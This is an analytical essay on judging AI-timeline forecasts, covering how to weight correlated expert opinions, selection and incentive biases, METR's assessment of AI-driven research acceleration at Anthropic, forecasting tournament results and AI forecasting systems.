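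She can learn more from the questions behind the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle genuinely new kinds of tasks. They also think people with long timelines would have to reconsider if AI automated more than half of AI research, or could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Such evidence bears on the date, contrary to the claim that nothing observable does. But it doesn't give anyone a track record of forecasting the event itself, and it only helps her compare the existing forecasts. If the evidence supports 30%, both she and her colleagues are wrong, and learning whose forecast is closer won't show that.

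Some of the evidence is also hard to get or to interpret. AI companies keep the best data on automated research to themselves. Even if outsiders could see those data, a rise in automation wouldn't necessarily mean that AI was about to improve faster, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation might be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress.

Forecasts of intermediate milestones can be checked, and even writers sceptical of AI forecasts accept that they are useful. Armstrong and Sotala recommend scoring the partial predictions that people make on the way to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that skill in predicting when AI will reach various milestones is evidence that someone will predict later ones well. A clearly worded question about next spring also provides the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, and leaves less time for a slowdown to upset the forecast.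 But someone who is good at predicting next spring may not be good at predicting when AI will be able to do every desk job, because her expertise could be uneven, like the auditors'.

Another reply to the sceptics is that people have to act anyway. Suppose our forecaster runs a charity that could spend $1 million on preparations now. The preparations would save it $5 million if the system arrives by the end of 2028 and would otherwise be useless, so they are worthwhile on average if the chance of arrival by then is above 20%. If she refuses to state a probability and doesn't prepare, she is acting as though the chance is below 20%, though her decision doesn't reveal an exact number.

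Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities for unique events against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a related objection, a reader who commented on their essay asked how they can be confident about what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it.

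A sceptic who has to act can still say how little she knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing a single probability with two numbers, which he calls Belief and Plausibility. He also has existential risk in mind, but he illustrates the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is one in six, because one side certainly has one. Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. One in three might be a reasonable single probability, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but it wouldn't show that half the die is unknown.

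Our forecaster could use the same method to report that the evidence gives her a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 60%. This would be more informative than 15% alone, but the charity's 20% threshold lies between the two numbers, so she would still have to decide whether to spend the money. The need to decide is a good argument against refusing to use probabilities at all, but it doesn't help her find out whether the probability she acts on is accurate.

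## How many independent opinions the surrounding experts represent

A linear pool moves our forecaster from 60% to 15% by counting her nine colleagues' forecasts as nine independent opinions. If most of them took their 10% from one respected professor, there may be only two or three independent opinions among them. Elga and Kelly both accept that copied opinions count for less. So two people could advise her differently, one to move to 15% and the other to stay much higher, and they may still agree about how to treat disagreement and differ only in their guesses about how her colleagues arrived at 10%.

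### Goldman's argument against counting heads

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since they all give the same answers, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing by asking them. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four are repeating it uncritically.

He proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. Learning what X believes multiplies the odds on H by

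P(X believes H, given H) / P(X believes H, given not-H).

Learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds again, by

P(Y believes H, given H and that X believes it) / P(Y believes H, given not-H and that X believes it).

If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence about H. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector.

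Let H be the claim that our forecaster's system won't arrive by the end of 2028. Suppose each colleague would endorse H 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One colleague's endorsement then doubles the odds of H, and nine fully independent endorsements multiply them by 512. If the other eight colleagues would go along with the first equally often whether H is true or false, all nine endorsements together only double the odds.

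Y's agreement with X can add evidence even if Y isn't completely independent of X. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y might reach H separately, for example by running her own experiment. Or she might listen to X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only after answering them. In both cases, she had some chance of noticing if X was wrong.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts' opinions are independent unless we have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often pick up ideas from the same third party. He also concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't expect a novice to believe the creationists. Goldman's conclusion helps outliers only if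 they are more reliable or more independent than the majority.

The philosopher David Coady agrees that novices often shouldn't decide by counting the experts on each side. But he argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's general principle is false and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to be cautious about the principle is that people usually choose whom to follow. Suppose two experts disagree, and a journalist who can't judge the question herself is fairly good at judging experts and sides with the right one 60% of the time. Her support multiplies the odds that her chosen expert is right by 1.5, even though she copied her opinion from that expert. She isn't a non-discriminating reflector by Goldman's definition, so this case doesn't refute his proof, but it does show that deference can carry more information than the example of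 the guru's followers suggests. When Scott Alexander defers to the AI Futures Project but prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's, his choice between them is itself some evidence.

### The effective number of opinions

Most experts are somewhere between copying and full independence. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, such as the logarithm of the number of years until the system arrives. Their errors average zero and all have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their average is then

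σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With no correlation it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller group of independent people, whose number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of opinions. If r is 0.5, a hundred experts count as about two, and adding more experts never raises that number above two. If r is 0.1, a hundred experts count as about nine.

If the errors of our forecaster's nine colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, the colleagues count as 1.8 independent opinions. If she is as accurate as any one of them and her errors are unrelated to theirs, the most accurate weighted average gives her estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 1.8), or 36%. With nine independent colleagues, her weight would be 10%. The formula is for estimates of a quantity, so applying these weights to probabilities is rough. Raising her weight from 10% to 36% would move her linear pool from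 15% to 28%, or her log-odds pool from 13% to 22%.

| Assumption about errors | Weight on the 60% view | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people err independently | 10% | 15% |
| The colleagues' errors correlate at 0.5, and hers are unrelated | 36% | 28% |
| The same, but her error variance is twice as large as each colleague's | 22% | 21% |
| All ten people's errors correlate at 0.5 | 10% | 15% |
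| The colleagues err independently, and she shares her view with a circle of twenty whose errors correlate at 0.8 | 12% for the whole circle | 16% |

She can't give her own forecast the 36% weight just because her colleagues resemble one another. She has read the same papers and used the same models, so she may well share their mistakes. If her errors correlate with theirs as strongly as theirs do with one another, she is one of ten similar people, and her weight goes back to 10%. If she is independent because she ignored most of the literature, she is probably less accurate too.

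The result reverses if she is the one who took her view from others. Suppose she belongs to a research group whose twenty members, including her, read one another's drafts and all say 60%. They outnumber her nine colleagues, and the linear pool, which weights everyone equally, would be 44%. But if the group's errors correlate at 0.8, its twenty members count as only 1.2 independent opinions. If the nine colleagues come from different fields and err independently, they outweigh the group by more than seven to one. She might feel that the other nineteen members have confirmed her forecast, but their agreement adds little evidence for it.

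Nobody can measure r directly for an event that happens only once, but errors on related questions provide a hint. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project's models had also made a large speedup look very unlikely. If METR's November estimate is right, all of them erred in the same direction. One shared error isn't enough to calculate a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat these forecasters as independent.

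### Who joins the group

A group can also mislead an outsider even when its members never influence one another. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 well-informed people expect very capable AI within five years, and 30% of those 200 go to work at AI companies or on AI safety, compared with 5% of the other 800. There are then 100 specialists, and 60 of them expect it within five years. A survey of the specialists would find a clear majority for short timelines, though only a fifth of the original 1,000 agree and nobody has learned anything by joining.

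The effective number of opinions doesn't reveal this selection bias, since all 100 specialists may have formed their views independently. An outsider has to ask whose views are missing from the group. AI Impacts tried to measure this effect and estimated a two-decade bias towards early dates. The bias can also be towards late dates. A university department where people think talk of AGI is silly won't attract many people who expect it soon, and our forecaster's nine colleagues might all work in such a department.

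In 2021, Karnofsky sympathised with a sceptic who found the discussion of transformative AI small, homogeneous and insular. Open Philanthropy had asked outsiders, including machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists, to review its technical reports. This is close to Goldman's second route to independence, because the reviewers read the arguments and then looked for mistakes. But Karnofsky recognised that the people with the best objections might find the subject too silly to engage with. He hoped that making the arguments better known would lead them to voice those objections.

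Selection doesn't always bias forecasts much. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist. They recruited partly through groups that study such systems, and warn that the panel probably includes too many people who find them plausible or important. The panel's median forecast was a 50% chance by 2050. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a larger and more representative group of AI researchers, as well as the American public, and also found a median of 2050 for both. The two surveys didn't ask quite the same question, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, it shows that an outsider can't assume a self-selected panel will give earlier dates.

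People may also join a field because they noticed good evidence before others did. A sceptic who dismisses every AI researcher as self-selected would have to dismiss most climate scientists for the same reason. It would help to know what the researchers forecast before they joined, and whether they have since changed their minds in response to evidence outsiders can examine.

### Money and social pressure

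A shared incentive can make people's errors similar even if they never talk to each other. If every employee of an AI company gives a date three years too early because they own its shares, the average of a thousand employees' forecasts will also be three years too early. Goldman thinks this kind of bias matters more when it affects a whole field. Researchers competing for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and a novice who asks others in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration. Incentives could also bias AI safety charities, whose donors may give more if the danger seems close, and commentators who have built an audience by calling AI overrated.

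Correcting for a company's interests is hard without knowing which way they bias its claims. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined its research, so it might have wanted to appear to be advancing quickly. Yet its public statement in August was cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

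Anthropic also has a reason not to report high numbers. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. An outsider who automatically adds a few years to any timeline Anthropic gives might therefore be adjusting in the wrong direction.

Social pressure and shared experience can also make a group's answers more alike. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought the tools had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest change in value of any subgroup. METR suspects this is because they were thinking of its earlier research, which found that people misjudge how AI affects their productivity. By contrast, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that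 they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had better models and answered a different question, so social influence doesn't explain the whole gap. But after hearing from one employee of METR or Anthropic, an outsider would probably learn less from a second employee of the same organization than from someone who works at neither.

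The formula shows how much it helps to ask different groups. If errors within a group correlate at 0.6, ten people from the same group count as about 1.6 opinions. Five people from each of two groups whose errors are unrelated count as about 2.9. Our forecaster would learn more from a few economists and chip engineers who have studied the question than from nine more people down the corridor.

### The METR estimate

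Private information makes it much harder to judge whether experts agree for good reasons. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use and called that figure very uncertain too.

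Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted it out of concern that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has continued at its old rate apart from one jump. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

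Goldman compares a novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. METR's researchers were like a witness at the scene. They saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and they interviewed about fifteen key staff, although Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive.

METR also doesn't seem to simply repeat what Anthropic believes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided so little evidence. In November, METR called the staff's estimates of their own productivity very weak evidence. Mowshowitz says METR had expected much less acceleration than it found, so it wasn't just confirming its own forecast.

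However, METR was independent mostly in how it interpreted the data. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis, so a mistake there could have misled both organisations. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and credits to use them, and it needs their cooperation to do this kind of work again. Infobae also reports two weaknesses in the method. The index of test scores covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If either misled METR, it could easily have misled Anthropic's own analysts too.

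Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the pace had really doubled, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Its report then multiplies the odds of a real doubling by four, so someone who started at 50% should now be 80% confident. If dependence on Anthropic's data raises the 20% to 40%, the report only doubles the odds, and the same person should be 67% confident. These percentages are invented, but an outsider who accepts or rejects METR's conclusion is relying on guesses like these.

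Several people and organisations have since agreed with METR, but most of them add little to that 67%. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agrees with the report, but METR got its data from Anthropic. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the British prime minister read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute also describes evidence of acceleration. The passages he read don't include the source of this evidence. The letter is a valuable second opinion if the institute ran its own tests, but it adds almost nothing if the institute relied on METR's report.

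Work that uses other data would be more informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, all his models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the code figure is Anthropic's report about itself. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that AI helped the company as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast would. Kwa's result is compatible with that, since a doubling is well short of a fourfold increase. Neither piece measures the overall pace of progress, which can rise much less than researchers' output if experiments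 also need more chips.

The shared source matters more to our forecaster than the exact speedup. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report led many people to reconsider their timelines, and it was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. If she now finds several prominent forecasters near her 60%, she should ask what each would have said without the report. They may have interpreted it independently, but they would all be wrong if the evidence behind it was misleading.

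Letting more people read the evidence would help. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If the committee's advisers read it and disagreed with METR, outsiders would learn that the evidence is less clear than the headline suggests. Their agreement would be some evidence that METR is right, because they might have found a mistake, but they would still be judging data that Anthropic supplied.

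## Whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to timelines

Even if our forecaster knew how many independent opinions her colleagues' forecasts represent, she would still have to decide whose to trust. She could decide by their scores on resolved questions if people who forecast the next year or two well also forecast AI timelines well. In one tournament, the same people answered both kinds of question.

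### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament (the XPT) that asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on one of these threats. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two numbers.

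Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts after reading other people's. They could earn money for accuracy, for persuading others and, on questions that won't resolve for decades, for predicting other participants' answers. Even so, few of them changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

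By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a gap that size means that a random member of the better group beats a random member of the worse one only about 55% of the time. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Our forecaster could therefore use someone's record on these questions to judge whether they are a serious forecaster, but it would be little help in choosing between two people who are.

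Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. So neither our forecaster nor her colleagues can claim that good judges predict even the near future better than they would by simply extending the trend.

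The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The people who did best on the 38 questions were about as worried about the rest of the century as those who did worst.

These estimates are about catastrophe, though, not about when AI will arrive. One person might expect very capable AI in 2028 and think it will be harmless, while another expects it in 2080 and thinks it will kill everyone. So our forecaster can't tell from this result whether accurate people have short or long timelines. It only shows that people on opposite sides of one kind of long-run question had similar short-run scores.

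A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that there is no link. Suppose the true correlation between short-run forecasting skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a fifth of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions, and luck for the rest. The measured correlation would then be about 0.13, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it more often than not.

Scores also can't separate people whose near-term forecasts agree. In the published account of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome.

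Alternatively, the near-term questions may not have touched on what people disagreed about. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement quoted its finding that the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-run indicators.

### Four outcomes that surprised both groups

Experts and superforecasters did give noticeably different answers about AI. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened and, in the last column, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

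| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters were more so. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who started with no preference between the groups would then be more than 98% confident that the experts understood AI progress better.

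The outcomes surely weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results. If all four reflect a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1, and the same person should be between 68% and 79% confident. If we make the intermediate assumption that the surprises correlate at 0.5, the formula for the effective number of opinions counts the four as 1.6, which gives a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. The formula wasn't designed for this, but 5 is probably much closer to the truth than 65.

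These four questions are also the ones on which AI did unexpectedly well. Experts did worse than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, experts expected more progress in the technology they study than superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI, which exceeded both groups' forecasts, and less accurate on climate technology, which fell short of them. The experts' success with AI may therefore owe less to insight than the table suggests.

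Suppose our forecaster started undecided and accepts the ratio of 5 to 1. She should be 83% confident that the experts' dates are better if skill on these questions carries over completely to timelines, and 50% confident if it doesn't carry over at all. If she gives each possibility equal weight, she should be 67% confident.

Tournament participants also forecast dates, but the experts' answers don't help our forecaster much. One question was when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. Hadshar gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. On a separate question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while AI experts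 gave 9%. Trusting the AI experts more would still leave someone a long way from 60% by the end of 2028.

Those forecasts date from 2022, and an expert who gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance had good reason to predict earlier dates once it happened. Also, only nine AI experts gave a date for the advanced system, and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

Some of the long-run answers were inconsistent too. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years (by the end of 2072). Superforecasters had put their median for the advanced system at 2060, but in the survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar thinks they saw AGI as a higher bar, which may explain much of that gap. But if a person's long-run forecast depends this much on wording, it will be hard to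 relate it to anything else about her.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. If he does, the outcome will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

### Forecasts about 2025 and 2026

The institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), provides a more recent test, since some of its questions concern the end of 2025 or 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several LEAP forecasts with what had happened by late October. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the comparison makes his side of the debate look good, but he also reports where he was wrong.

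| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, "more bullish than most": 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
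| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most panelists: none by now | None |

The expert forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a lower result than Todd's, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scoring 33% on one quarter's problems after the survey closed. Even that score reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

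Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The size of the error depends heavily on the measure. Forecasts of test scores were years too late, the panel's task-length forecast was about eight months late, and superforecasters' revenue forecast was at least five months late.

Todd thinks his early forecasts underestimated progress mainly because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated how quickly a low test score can rise. If a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year gives 20% two years later, but doubling every year gives 40%.

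If Todd is right, much of the table reflects one fact, that a fast trend didn't slow down. People with short timelines mostly expected it to continue and deserve some credit for that, but they may have got it right without special skill.

Epoch AI checked a different set of forecasts about the end of 2025, and they were more accurate than Todd's title implies. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on two other tests. It was far off on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where it was 20 percentage points too low.

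AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period, with mixed results. The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers seven years later and found that the researchers as a whole seemed to have got the pace "just right". A survey from December 2024 looks much worse. Todd reports that its median forecast, from more than 1,000 researchers, was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians may take years to validate the proof, but Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. He was wrong about this too, having given a Millennium solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

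Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author, language models surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Anyone who shifted all her AI forecasts earlier would therefore have made some of them worse.

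Most people's forecasts for 2026 were too slow, but whether their forecasts of our forecaster's event are also too slow depends on how errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Todd says AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months mostly took between six and eighteen. Those six-month forecasts fit two explanations equally well. Leaders may overlook up to a year of delay whatever the date, or everything may take up to three times as long as they think. If a leader expects the system in four years, that forecast would be at most a year early under the first explanation but could be eight years early under the second.

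### Capabilities and social effects

The writer Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right. He denies that this gives them authority on whether AI will transform the world, because he sees little sign of the growth, job losses or upheaval in daily life that many of them also expected.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists illustrates the difference. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and whose work underlies much of modern AI, said in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes his later explanation. He hadn't expected cheaper readings to lead hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He says AI is now replacing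 that part of the work.

Hinton's first mistake wouldn't affect our forecaster much, because she is forecasting ability, not employment. For the same reason, Hanania's objection is much weaker against her than against someone who predicts mass unemployment in 2028.

The second mistake is more worrying for her. A person can correctly predict how AI will do on every test of reading scans and still be wrong about when it could do a radiologist's whole job, if the job includes things nobody tests. Her 60% forecast is for a system that can do *any* desk job as well as a top professional. A good record of predicting FrontierMath results supports that forecast less than a good record of predicting when AI could take over particular jobs from start to finish.

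Forecasts of social effects also varied in accuracy. Forecasters underestimated how much money AI companies would earn and how much people would use AI at work, though both depend on customers as well as on technology. They were right that GDP and employment wouldn't change much by now, but this was easy to forecast, because anyone who assumed no change would have said the same. Todd was too cautious about mathematics and programming, but his revenue forecast may turn out too high. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

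In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier, but their median dates for AGI were still around the middle of the century. Our forecaster may think they should have moved further, but the panel can reply that they have learned much more about how AI performs on tests than about how it performs in whole jobs.

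### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over periods as long as the gap between short and long timelines. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on long-run questions is slow, and that it is hard to find near-term events that reliably indicate how such questions will turn out.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with distance on borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

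This is some of the best evidence that near-term skill can carry over. If knowledge of a subject gives people an edge over five years, it may still help them over twenty-five. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that rarely change, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, and forecasters can learn from earlier cases which ones are likely to try. The pace of AI progress has changed within the last three years, and there are no earlier cases of the event our forecaster cares about.

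Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" shows how someone can get most of the near-term picture right and still give a doubtful date. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon developers would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through greater computing power, when many critics disagreed, but considers her central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, so the twenty years are the gap between her date and later forecasts, including her own, which had moved to 2040 by 2022.

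Different estimates of a growth rate can lead to very different timelines. As an invented example, suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as developers had in 2020, where "effective" includes gains from better algorithms. If effective computation grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, developers reach that amount in about 33 years, or 2053. If it grows by a factor of 5, they reach it in about 17 years, or 2037. Forecasters can check the growth rate within a couple of years, so in this case a near-term record can help them remove much of the error.

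They can't show whether the trillion is right. If the true requirement is a thousand times smaller, the faster growth rate brings the date forward by another four years, and no test score or revenue figure would have revealed the mistake in advance. Our forecaster and a colleague could have identical track records on computing power and algorithms and still disagree about how much of each her system requires.

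### AI systems as forecasters

Our forecaster might also use an AI forecasting system, which has no career incentives. Most of these systems are language models that search the news, look up how often similar events have happened and produce a probability. They have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to be better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters.

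A year later the gap had almost closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark of regularly updated questions. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

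In a separate Metaculus series, ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead fell from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The last two gaps were too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

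Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised doubts about ForecastBench before the July announcement. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are answering different questions and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, which suit machines. New systems are also tested so often that one may pass by luck. A slightly weaker system with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts. These objections don't explain the results in the Metaculus contests, which used different questions and different human opponents.

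LEAP had asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Matching that score is not the same as beating it, but if AI systems pull ahead soon, all three groups will again have predicted too late a date, and this time the superforecasters will have been the closest. They know more about forecasting than AI experts do, so which group to trust about AI may depend on which part of AI the question is about.

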